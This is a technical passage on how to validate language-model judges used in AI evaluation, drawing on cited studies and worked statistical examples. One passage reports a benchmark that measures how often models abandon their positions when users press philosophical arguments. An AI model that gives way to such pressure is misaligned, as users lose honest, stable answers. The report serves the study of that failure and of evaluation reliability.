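This rises with the true score b as long as p and q add up to more than 1. The judge then keeps the systems in the right order but shrinks the gaps between their scores. Dorner and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately bad judge on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The judge used the correct answer as its key 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, yet it ranked the models almost perfectly. A judge that graded both right and wrong answers correctly 60% of the time would give X an average of 54 and Y an average of 55.6. That order is correct, but a developer would need roughly thirty times as many items to detect the difference as with a perfect judge.

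A judge with 60% agreement can rank systems better than one with 90% if the less accurate judge's errors don't depend on which system it is grading. But judges' errors often do depend on the system. Language models tend to rate their own outputs too highly, and a judge may make the same mistakes as some systems but not others.

Shared mistakes can even reverse a whole ranking. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions by using its own answers as the key, and 80 of those answers are right. System A is right on the same 80 questions and 5 more, and system B is right on the same 80 and 12 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks a system right only when the system repeats its mistake, so A scores 95 and B scores 88, although B is better. Dorner and colleagues prove that when each question has only two possible answers and every system is right wherever the judge is right,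 a system scores lower the more it improves on the judge.

They illustrated the problem on MMLU with models from 2024. They used GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were correct, as the key for grading Claude Sonnet and several fictitious models, which they made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. The resulting ranking was badly wrong. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, graded the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024. Its grades changed the models' order considerably but didn't fully reverse it.

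Those judges are now far out of date, and a more accurate judge makes fewer mistakes that other systems could avoid. A judge that examines an answer's reasoning may also correctly rate a better answer above its own. But the problem depends on how good the judge is relative to the systems it grades, so it can return whenever developers use an established judge to grade a stronger new model.

### Judges that miss bad answers

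Many judges err mainly by accepting output they should reject. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had classified the feedback from six of the models. Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias.

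The agreement rate doesn't show how poorly the judge recognised invalid feedback, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that recognised 96% of the valid feedback and 25% of the invalid feedback would agree with the experts on about 91% of items, slightly less than the 92.5% or so for a program that accepted everything.

Choosing the judge with the highest agreement could let more invalid feedback through. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. At these rates, its agreement would be about 82%, nine points lower than that of a judge that catches less than half as much invalid feedback. A developer who wants to keep invalid feedback away from students might still prefer Gemini. To make that choice, the developer needs separate error rates for valid and invalid feedback, and a validation sample with enough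 invalid feedback to estimate them.

Agreeableness also makes systems look more alike than they are. The experts accepted 86.5% of GPT-4's feedback and 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's. If a judge accepted 96% of the valid feedback from each model and rejected only 25% of the invalid feedback, its acceptance rates would be 93.2% and 95.0%, which would shrink the gap from nearly nine points to less than two.

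The actual judges also differed a lot from each other. They estimated that between 75.2% and 97.6% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback was valid, while the experts' figure was 92.8%. The judges usually scored too high, but the largest error for any of the six models was the lowest of these estimates, which was 17.6 points below the experts' figure.

Using more judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 found 19.2% of the invalid feedback, and rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected found 30.9%. Every judge missed the same quarter or so of the invalid feedback, so no voting rule could have found all of it. Jain and colleagues got better estimates by using human labels to correct for each judge's error rates.

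Newer judges can also be too lenient, as the one in *BLUEX v2* was. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with clinicians on 50 responses, and all four were more lenient than the stricter clinician. That clinician accepted 26 responses and another accepted 35, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted 42. Of the 24 responses that the stricter clinician rejected, GPT-5.5 accepted 17. Requiring all four judges to accept a response roughly halved this number, but so did using Grok alone. The sample is small, and the clinicians disagreed with each other, so it isn't certain how many of these acceptances were mistakes. But GPT-5.5 accepted more responses than either clinician, so it was too lenient by either one's standard.

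### One score for many criteria

Many judges grade each answer on several criteria, such as accuracy and tone, and developers often report a single agreement figure for all of them. That figure can make a judge look good at its task even when it can't apply any of the criteria.

Suppose people check 100 replies against two criteria and find that 90 meet the first and 10 meet the second. A program always answers "yes" for the first criterion and "no" for the second, without reading the replies. It agrees with people on 90% of verdicts, but its kappa on each criterion is 0. Pooling all 200 verdicts raises kappa to 0.80. People and the program each answer "yes" to half of the pooled questions, so chance agreement falls from 90% to 50%, and the program scores well because its fixed answers match the usual verdict on each criterion.

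Real benchmarks show a milder version of this effect. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how language models support people in a crisis, uses criteria that range from rarely met to nearly always met. The kappa between a panel of judges and the human labels was 0.73 for all verdicts pooled, but averaged 0.56 when calculated separately for each dimension. The human raters' agreement with each other fell even more, from 0.64 to 0.43. The researchers attribute most of the drop to the uneven frequency of verdicts rather than to confusion among raters, so the lower figures may understate the raters' skill. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that pooling also raised agreement among its human raters, and recommends interpreting a judge's agreement with people one dimension at a time.

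Agreement can vary widely between criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models judged replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their majority vote had an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but the kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 for "Embellishes" to 0.97 for "No Referral".

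Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared judges with three communication experts on 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The raters used 21 criteria from four frameworks. The weighted kappa between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median rating had a median of 0.60, but ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. Some of the results were:

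| Criterion | Pairs of experts | Judge with experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Relevance | 0.44 to 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 |

Some of this variation comes from the criteria. The judge generally agreed more with the experts on criteria where the experts agreed more with each other (the two sets of kappas had a correlation of 0.67). Kumar and colleagues found that experts agreed more on visible features, such as whether the supporter asked questions, than on criteria that required guessing what someone felt or intended.

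But this doesn't fully explain the low score for dismissing emotions. The experts agreed moderately with each other on that criterion, but the judge barely agreed with them, even though comparison with a pooled rating usually favours a judge. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), the announcement of the published study, describes the models as almost as good as experts. That is fair for most of the criteria, but this judge did worst on the criterion a developer would need to detect an assistant that brushes aside people's distress.

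The choice of cut-off can hide weak agreement too. Kumar and colleagues converted the rating scales into yes-or-no labels and calculated F1, a common measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. For each of the nine criteria in one framework, at least one cut-off gave an F1 of 100%, although most of the weighted kappas were between 0.4 and 0.6. This can happen when nearly every conversation is on the same side of the cut-off.

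Pooling different tasks can also hide disagreement. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve people and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks. Both groups looked highly reliable when the researchers pooled the items, but the models agreed with each other much less on the open-ended tasks. Agreement between people and models also depended on the scale, and was highest when they scored from 0 to 5 and lowest when they scored from 0 to 10.

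A benchmark can also rank systems correctly without measuring each quality correctly. ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for AI-written research reports, averages four scores, which cover whether a report includes the necessary points, stays relevant, and cites sources that support its claims. Researchers often validate such benchmarks by asking experts which report they prefer overall. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, did this for ScholarQA-CS2 and also had experts rate the qualities separately. They concluded that overall preferences are best suited to checking the ranking of whole systems, and that checking a particular score requires human ratings of the quality it measures. If the citation scores were useless, the average might still rank systems well because of the other scores, but a developer who relied on the citation scores alone would be misled.

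### Consistent judges can be wrong

Developers also test judges by running them several times on the same items. This requires no human labels, and a judge whose verdicts change between runs is clearly unreliable. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, because a judge can make the same mistake on every run.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which each scored 300 replies from 0 to 100 three times. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of replies, and Qwen did for 92.3%. Nine people scored the same replies, and the average correlation between two of them was 0.97. The judges' correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.34 for Qwen. On average, LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high and Qwen's almost 10.

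The nine raters agreed unusually closely, so disagreement among people can't explain these results. But both judges are small, and the replies came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so the size of the gap may be different with stronger judges or better replies.

Norman and colleagues found that a judge can be consistent across repeated runs and still favor answers in one position. A judge that always picked the first answer, for example, would be perfectly consistent. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge that ignored the order would choose the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time, but it was also the most consistent judge they tested, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose one position about 62.5% of the time.

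Of the 16 judges given both tests, only these two combined very high consistency with a strong position bias, and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias. But if a developer always shows the new system's answer first, a judge that prefers the first position will favour the new system. The developer can detect this bias without human labels by showing the judge each pair in both orders.

Developers can also make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. They can lower the language model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, which reduces random variation in its verdicts but leaves any systematic error in place. Earlier studies cited by Norman and colleagues found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of 1.

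Agreement between different judges is somewhat better evidence, because different models might make different mistakes. Their disagreements can expose a problem that repeated runs of one judge would miss. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but often contradicted each other, especially about cultural sensitivity. They agreed more about whether a reply was a refusal, which is easier to see in the text.

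Judges that agree may share a mistake. Jain and colleagues' 14 judges, for example, all accepted the same invalid feedback. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that judges agreed with each other more than with people. The best judge came within the range of human raters on task quality, but stayed well outside it on two sets of more subjective criteria. A developer who uses a second judge's verdicts in place of human labels is therefore likely to overestimate how well the first matches people, particularly on subjective questions.

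## How much human labelling is still needed once a judge is in use?

After using human labels to approve a judge, a developer can use the same labels to measure how far off the judge's average score is, then keep using the judge and correct for that error. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Many developers instead set the labels aside once they have approved the judge.

Suppose a judge grades 10,000 replies from a chatbot and passes 80% of them. People then label 200 of these replies, chosen at random. On those 200, the judge passes 82% and people pass 74%, so the judge is 8 points too lenient. The corrected estimate is the judge's average on all the replies plus the average difference between people and judge:

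80% + (74% − 82%) = 72%

The human average of 74% is also an unbiased estimate, but it doesn't use the judge's verdicts. The judge passed 82% of the sample but only 80% of all the replies, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many good replies.

Human labels can be used to correct a judge's scores however biased the judge is, provided that the labelled items are a random sample of the items it grades. The developer can't also use those items to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then make fewer errors on them than on the rest. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each system in a comparison, and correcting the scores however closely the judge agrees with humans. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 on pass-or-fail labels still led to false findings of a difference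 between systems about 37% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared translation systems on real data using GEMBA, a metric based on a language model. Without human labels, GEMBA's 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Correcting the intervals with human labels raised this to close to 95%, and they were still narrower than intervals from the human labels alone.

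### How many labels a judge can save

Let y be the human score for an item and s the judge's score. With n human labels and no judge, the variance of the estimated average is Var(y)/n. A more general version of the correction is

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on labelled items)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge and gives 74% in the example, and setting it to 1 gives 72%. If the judge has scored a practically unlimited number of items, the variance is

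Var(y − λs)/n = [Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, s) + λ² Var(s)]/n

The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(y, s)/Var(s). It then equals (1 − ρ²)Var(y)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the human score y and the judge score s. This makes the n labels as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) labels without a judge, so the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²).

In the example, suppose the judge passed 20 of the replies that people failed and failed 4 that people passed. Then ρ² is about 0.45 and the best λ is about 0.77, which gives an estimate of 72.5%. The margin of error falls from about 6.1 points with the human labels alone to 4.5, so the 200 human labels now give the same precision as about 360 would without the judge.

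Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail scores and randomly chosen labels, no other unbiased method does better without modelling how the scores depend on the items. Running the judge on more items helps only up to this limit.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same relationship to plan studies in two stages. The judge scores everything in the first stage, and people score a random subsample in the second. If a study would need n* human labels without a judge, and the judge scores N items, the number of human labels needed is

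n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

As N grows, this approaches n*(1 − ρ²) but never falls below it. For a study that would otherwise need 200 human labels, the formula gives:

| ρ² | Human labels needed with 2,000 judge scores | With unlimited judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 164 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 20 |

The developer has to guess ρ² before collecting the labels, usually from a pilot study. Kim warns that guessing too high leads to too few labels, and suggests planning with a deliberately low guess. Arawjo found that a judge becomes worthwhile at a ρ² of about 0.4, where it increased the value of the labels about 1.5 times, and that it brings little benefit below 0.2.

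A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the human labelling needed. If most answers are right, a judge that passes most of them at random will usually agree with people, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with theirs (ρ = 0), so it saves no labels.

### The factor-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's agreement with the correct labels is at least one half and no higher than the system's true score. Such a judge, which is no better at judging than the system is at the task, can therefore at best halve the number of human labels needed, even with unlimited judge scores.

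This is because the judge then makes at least as many mistakes as the system. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes, so its agreement rate is 90%. If the judge passes everything, its scores carry no information. If it catches 50 of the wrong answers and fails 50 right ones, half of the answers it fails are right, and ρ² is about 0.20. The best case is a judge that catches all 100 wrong answers but also fails 100 right ones. Half of the answers it fails are still right, but ρ² rises to 0.44, which makes each human label worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

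The limit is much lower if the system is right on every question the judge gets right and on some the judge gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues show that, in this case, the judge can increase the value of the labels by at most 12.5% for questions with two possible answers. In the earlier example, where a judge used its own answers as the key and ranked two systems better than itself in the wrong order, the gain would be only about 1% for each system. Human labels could correct the ranking, but the judge would help very little.

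Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible savings in labelling on real benchmarks. On MMLU, they used leading models from 2024 as judges and treated each judge's answers as the answer key. The value of the labels doubled only when these models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker system. With other systems, it often rose by far less, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the system. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts never doubled the value of the experts' labels, though they came close for some systems.

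The savings consistently increased when the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave the probability it assigned to each answer instead of marking it right or wrong. They stayed below a factor of two for the stronger Claude 3.5 but slightly exceeded it for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge.

The theorem doesn't apply when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the system. A judge that makes half as many can multiply the value of the human labels by up to four, and one that makes a tenth as many by up to twenty. A judge can make fewer mistakes when the system under test is weak, for example because a developer wants a cheap model for a simple job, when the developer has enough data to train a specialist judge, or when judging is much easier than doing the task.

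Detailed criteria can make judging easier. For example, it is easy to check whether a particular cell in a financial model contains the right value, even though writing a good model is hard. On such criteria, the judge for MKA, Google DeepMind's benchmark of professional tasks, had a kappa of 0.91 with experts. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this implies a correlation of at least about 0.91. If the correlation is as high for a single system as it was across the sample, the judge could make each human verdict as informative as nearly six without the judge. The factor-two limit is therefore most relevant to tasks where the judge has to know the answer itself.

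### Choosing which items people label

A developer can also use the judge's scores to choose the sample. In the chatbot example, random sampling happened to select too many replies that the judge had passed. The developer could instead have sampled 160 of the replies the judge passed and 40 of those it failed. The sample would then have matched their shares of the whole and needed no correction.

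For a pass-or-fail judge, this uses the same information as the correction. People passed 144 (88%) of the 164 sampled replies that the judge passed, and 4 (11%) of the 36 that it failed. Weighting these rates by 80% and 20% gives 72.5%, the same as the correction with the best λ.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much each use of the judge's scores helps. They hid existing human labels and revealed a quarter of them under different sampling plans. In the simplest plan, they sorted items into ten groups by judge score, sampled from each group in proportion to its size, and averaged the human labels. For human preferences between AI answers, sampling without these groups raised the average squared error by 7% to 62%. For AttributedQA, where people check whether cited evidence supports an answer, it more than doubled the error for most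 of the 19 systems. Such a large benefit is plausible there because checking a citation is probably easier than finding both the answer and the evidence.

Once the sample was grouped this way, also correcting the estimate reduced the squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%, even with the best possible linear correction, which a developer couldn't know in advance. But ten groups can be too many for a small sample. With 100 labels on a set that already had four task categories, ten groups per category left most groups with only two labels, and five per category worked better.

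Having people label more of the items on which the judge is unsure can reduce error or increase it. When Liu and colleagues tried this method on AttributedQA, the change in squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. The increase came from an overconfident judge. It was almost certain about the group of answers with the highest scores, so the method cut that group's human labels from 25 to 5, but people accepted only 77% of those answers.

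Kim calculates smaller savings from dividing the labels according to how well the judge predicts human judgments on each kind of item. If ρ² is 0.8 for one kind and 0.1 for another, an unequal split needs up to 12.9% fewer labels. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, it saves just over 2%. Proportional sampling is the safer default because a wrong guess about where the judge is reliable can increase the number of labels needed by much more than this.

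The best design also depends on whether the developer wants to score one system or compare two. Liu and colleagues found that scoring each system more accurately didn't always make it easier to pick the best one. For comparisons, Gao and colleagues recommend having people grade both systems on the same inputs. In their translation data, using different inputs raised the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. With shared inputs, the label savings depend on how well the judge predicts the difference between the two systems' human scores on each input. If the squared correlation between the human and judge differences is 0.4, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by about 40%.

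### Judges that abstain

Prediction-powered inference improves the estimate of an average, but it doesn't identify which individual verdicts are wrong. A developer who needs reliable verdicts on single items can let the judge abstain when its confidence is low. The method in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) guarantees a level of agreement with people that the developer chooses, such as 90%, by finding a confidence threshold above which the judge meets it.

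The threshold comes from a few hundred items with human labels. The method starts with a very high threshold and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the items above it. If they disagree on 12 of 200 such items, the observed rate is 6%, but the true rate could be higher. The method therefore calculates an upper limit that holds with 90% confidence, which is about 9% here. This is below the permitted 10% disagreement, so the method lowers the threshold. If there are then 20 disagreements on 250 items, the upper limit is about 11%, and the method returns to the last threshold that passed. Agreement on new items above that threshold will meet the target with 90% confidence, provided the new items come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

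The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the judge will then abstain more often. Language models tend to overestimate how often people will agree with them. Jung and colleagues therefore gave the judge examples of several people's preferences, had it predict each person's choice, and used the average prediction as its confidence. To save money, they started with a small model, Mistral 7B, and passed low-confidence items to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence was also too low, the system abstained.

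When the target for agreement with people is higher, the judges leave more items without a verdict. *Trust or Escalate* reports that on pairs of summaries, the judges gave verdicts on 96.0% of items at a target of 70% agreement, 77.9% at 80%, 55.7% at 90% and 28.9% at 95%. On Chatbot Arena conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it judged every item. With a target of 85%, the three models together gave verdicts on 63.2% of items. They met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, about as often as guaranteed. These are old models, and stronger judges would probably give verdicts on more items.

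The items on which the judges abstained were also somewhat harder for people. On average, 81.5% of raters chose the majority answer on these items, compared with 90.2% on the rest. Sending the abstained items to people is a natural next step, though Jung and colleagues didn't test it. At the 90% target for summaries, people would have to label about 4,430 of every 10,000 items, whereas a few hundred random labels can be enough to correct an average.

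Dorner and colleagues object that a judge's abstentions can introduce a new bias if they depend on which system is being tested. Suppose two systems each give 80 right answers out of 100, and the judge agrees with people every time it gives a verdict. It abstains on 15 of the first system's wrong answers and 15 of the second system's right ones. Among the answers it judges, the first system scores 80 out of 85, or 94%, and the second 65 out of 85, or 76%, even though the two systems are equally good.

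Having people label the missing 15 answers would solve the problem in this example, but real judges also make mistakes on the answers they judge. If a judge covers 55.7% of a system's answers with 90% agreement, and all its mistakes are in the same direction, the system's score will still be off by about 5.6 points. A developer who wants to rank systems should also have people label a random sample of the confident verdicts for each system, and correct the average as before.

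Jung and colleagues tested whether the guarantee holds for new systems by setting the threshold on answers from some models and applying it to answers from others. With a target of 85% agreement, coverage fell to 55.4%, but the judges still met the target in 91% of runs. The result is encouraging, but it pools several unfamiliar systems, so agreement could be below the target for one of them.

### Systems that may be stronger than their judge

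Developers often most want to save human labels when they evaluate a new system, because they know little about it and need results quickly. But if the system is better than its judge, the theorem shows that using the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed. Developers also can't substitute labels from older systems for new ones, because the judge's bias can change from one system to the next.

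Comparing two systems can still take hundreds of human labels, even with a judge. Suppose one system is right 90% of the time and another 87%, and people grade separate random samples from each. A margin of error of three points on the difference requires about 870 human labels per system. If the judge is no better than either system, it can at best halve that number, to about 435. Grading both systems on the same questions may reduce the number further.

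A developer who relies on older systems to decide how many labels to collect may also collect too few. A judge that makes far fewer mistakes than last year's system may have a ρ² of 0.8 on that system's answers, which suggests that 40 labels combined with the judge's scores give an estimate as precise as 200 labels alone. If ρ² falls to 0.3 on a stronger system, the estimate is only as precise as one from about 57 labels. The developer can detect the drop by recalculating ρ² from the new labels, and can then collect more if necessary, as long as the people who provide them can still tell right answers from wrong ones.

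## What happens when qualified raters disagree?

Certifying or correcting a judge requires a human label for each item, but competent people often label the same item differently. He and colleagues reanalysed software ratings in which six people scored commit messages from 0 to 4 on how well each described what had changed. They found that all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages, and that the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart on nearly half. Taking the median reduces each message's scores to a single gold label, which doesn't show whether the raters agreed.

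### Three causes of disagreement

Suppose five people rate the online comment "Only an idiot would cycle on that road". Three call it acceptable and two call it toxic, so the majority label is "acceptable". The information lost by keeping only that label depends on why the other two disagreed.

The two raters in the minority may have been careless. If they skimmed the thread and wrongly thought the writer was insulting another user, the majority vote discards their mistakes and improves the gold label. This only works while careless raters are in the minority, since three careless raters can outvote two attentive ones.

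The criteria may have been unclear. If the instructions forbid insults but don't specify whether an insult needs a target, the two dissenters read the rule more broadly than the other three raters. Taking the majority vote then discards the evidence that the rule is incomplete, and an automated judge that applies the broader reading is marked wrong. One more sentence in the instructions would probably have led all five raters to the same verdict.

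Raters may also disagree because the criteria allow more than one defensible verdict. Suppose the instructions ask whether the comment is rude enough to put a reasonable reader off the discussion. All five raters can understand the question and read the comment carefully, yet differ about how much rudeness a reasonable reader tolerates. The majority vote then discards the fact that two of the five judged the comment too rude, and gives it the same label as a comment that all five accept.

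The count is three to two in every case, so a developer can't tell the cause from it. The developer can ask the same people to rate the comment again a week later, when careless raters will often change their verdicts. The next step is to ask the raters who gave the same verdict twice for their reasons, clarify the rule and collect new labels. If raters still disagree after both steps, the criteria probably allow more than one verdict.

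### Rating indeterminacy and forced choice

A rater may consider several ratings of an item correct because the criteria have more than one valid interpretation. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. Even a single rater may think that both "toxic" and "acceptable" are reasonable verdicts on the cycling comment. Most validation studies use forced choice, where the rater must pick one rating. The alternative is to ask for every rating that could reasonably apply, which the researchers call a response set.

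Under forced choice, raters who find several verdicts defensible must still pick one, so their answers depend partly on how they choose. If a comment could defensibly be called either "toxic" or "acceptable", people might give the writer the benefit of the doubt and choose "acceptable", while a cautious model chooses "toxic". Their labels would then differ even though they see the comment in the same way. A model that sees the comment quite differently can also match people's choices by luck.

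The following example adapts one from the paper. It shows how 100 people would rate a comment, and how two judges would rate it if each ran 100 times:

| | People | Judge V | Judge W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is defensible | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Only "acceptable" is defensible | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Both are defensible | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Choice when both are defensible | acceptable | toxic | toxic |
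| Forced choices of "toxic" | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Response sets that include "toxic" | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Response sets that include "acceptable" | 60 | 100 | 60 |

When raters must choose one label, Judge V matches people perfectly and Judge W is ten points off. But Judge W's response sets, the labels it considers defensible, match people's exactly, while Judge V always considers "acceptable" defensible, although 40 of the people reject that label. If a website hides comments that at least 45% of people would accept as toxic, it would hide this one based on people's response sets or Judge W's, but leave it up based on Judge V's.

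The researchers prove that forced choices alone can't reveal the response sets unless every item has only one defensible rating. Their preferred measure therefore compares response sets directly. For each item, let h be the share of people whose response set includes a given option, and j the same share for the judge. The measure is

mean squared error = average over items of Σ(h − j)²

where the sum runs over the options. For the comment in the table, Judge V's error is (0.5 − 0.4)² + (0.6 − 1)² = 0.17, and Judge W's is 0.

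Guerdan and colleagues advise developers to first remove the indeterminacy where they can, for example by adding a "maybe" or "tie" option and defining when to use it. A developer who already has forced-choice labels can collect both forced-choice and response-set labels on a small subset, then use these to estimate the response sets for the rest. If only forced choices are available, the researchers recommend comparing the judge with the full distribution of human votes instead of the majority vote.

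Guerdan and colleagues tested 9 commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, fluency and whether a summary matches its source. They picked the best judge by each measure and checked how well it filtered out unwanted outputs and estimated what share of outputs has some property. Judges picked by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than judges picked with response sets.

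This figure is the largest loss, and it depends partly on a simulation. The existing human labels were forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how many of the people who chose, say, "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". They varied this share over the range they found among the models (10% to 53% on fluency). When the share was below about 20% to 30%, comparing full vote distributions worked nearly as well as using response sets. On some tasks, standard validation still picked the best judge. The experiment is good evidence that forced choice can lead a developer to pick the wrong judge, but it doesn't establish how often this happens with real raters.

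### Matching a weak human baseline

When people barely agree with each other, an automated judge can easily agree with them as well as they do with each other. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) tested whether language models abandon their positions when users present philosophical arguments, such as the claim that a model's values are only a story it tells afterwards. GPT-4o, the judge, compared each reply with the model's original position and recorded whether the model had held it, partly given way or fully given way. On 30 items labelled by two people, their kappa with each other for the distinction between holding and giving way was 0.395, and the judge's kappas with them were 0.405 and 0.469.

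These results give no reason to think the judge is worse than a second human rater. They also fit Au and Noronha's explanation that most errors come from ambiguous cases. Their percentages imply that the two people disagreed on nine items about whether the model had given way, and that seven of these disagreements were between "held" and "partly".

But 30 items are far too few to show that the judge is as good as a person. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the human kappa runs from about 0.06 to 0.73. The judge's kappa was somewhat higher, at 0.514, on all 152 items with a human label, but most of those items have no human baseline.

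The ambiguity also affects the benchmark's results, because its main score counts partly giving way as a failure. On this score, Ministral 8B failed 86.7% of the time and Nemotron 3 Super 23.3%. If only fully giving way counts as a failure, the rates are 12.2% and 10.0%. Nearly all of the gap between these models therefore comes from responses classed as partly giving way, the category that people found hardest to tell apart from holding firm. An automated evaluator that matches the human baseline doesn't solve this, since the people couldn't reliably tell the two apart either.

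An automated judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make obvious mistakes. Suppose that everyone agrees on 20 of 100 items, and that on each of the other 80 a random person gives the more popular verdict 75% of the time. Two people will agree on all 20 clear items and about 50 of the disputed ones, or 70% of the total. A judge that always gives the popular verdict on disputed items will agree with a person on about 60 of them, so it can get half of the clear items wrong and still reach 70%. A developer can catch these mistakes by separately checking the items on which people are unanimous.

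A low correlation with people is just as hard to interpret when the people disagree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three different prompts. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, compared the analyses with the court's reasoning and scored how comprehensive each step was. Three judge models did the same. The judge models' scores correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33, and the researchers concluded that the models were consistent but not a valid substitute for people.

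The students' own alpha was 0.09. They usually gave high scores and were within one point of each other 87% of the time, so the low alpha partly reflects how little the scores varied. But it also means that their average is a poor yardstick for telling one analysis from another. If two raters' scores correlate at r, another rater of the same kind should correlate with the average of k raters at about

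r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.09 and k = 3, this is 0.14, so we would expect a fourth student to score slightly lower than the worst judge. The estimate is rough because alpha, unlike a correlation, also counts differences in strictness as disagreement. But even if r were 0.2, the fourth student would reach only 0.29, within the judges' range. The low correlations therefore show neither that the judges are worse than another student nor that they are good.

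The judges agreed with each other much more than the students did, at an alpha of 0.41. Raina and colleagues attribute this to a pattern that the models share. The judges' scores might instead reflect real differences that the students scored inconsistently. Deciding between these explanations would require a better reference, such as scores from more raters or more experienced ones. The averages are more informative than the single scores. On average, all three students and all three judges scored the expert-written prompt highest, the one based on the court's official guide second and the basic one lowest. This supports using the judges to compare the prompts, though with only three prompts, a random ranking would match one time in six.

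Matching the level of agreement between human raters is much stronger evidence for an automated judge when that level is high. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, pairs of experts had kappas of 0.62 to 0.91, and the automated judges had kappas of 0.66 to 0.88 with individual experts. A judge could hardly reach such values by guessing the most common verdict on disputed items.

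Developers can also set a minimum for human reliability before they look at the judge's results. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* did this for its two sets of sentence pairs, and excluded QFrBLiMP from its main decision because the results from two halves of the human panel didn't match closely enough. It also measured how many human raters each model was equivalent to at finding bad pairs. The best model on each set matched one person but not a panel of three.

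### Whose ratings count

Who should supply the labels depends on the question. If an assistant explains a diagnosis, doctors can better judge whether the explanation is correct, and patients can better judge whether they understand it. If doctors and patients each give one overall verdict, they may disagree because they are answering different questions. Asking each group only the question it can answer removes that disagreement.

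For some questions, it is harder to choose which group of raters to use. Law students can check whether an analysis covers the steps that the court's case law requires, but practising human rights lawyers might give more weight to whether its argument would persuade a court. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, cites earlier evidence that LLM judges' agreement with people varies with the raters' expertise. An LLM judge that passes a test of agreement with students may therefore fail the same test with specialists, or the reverse.

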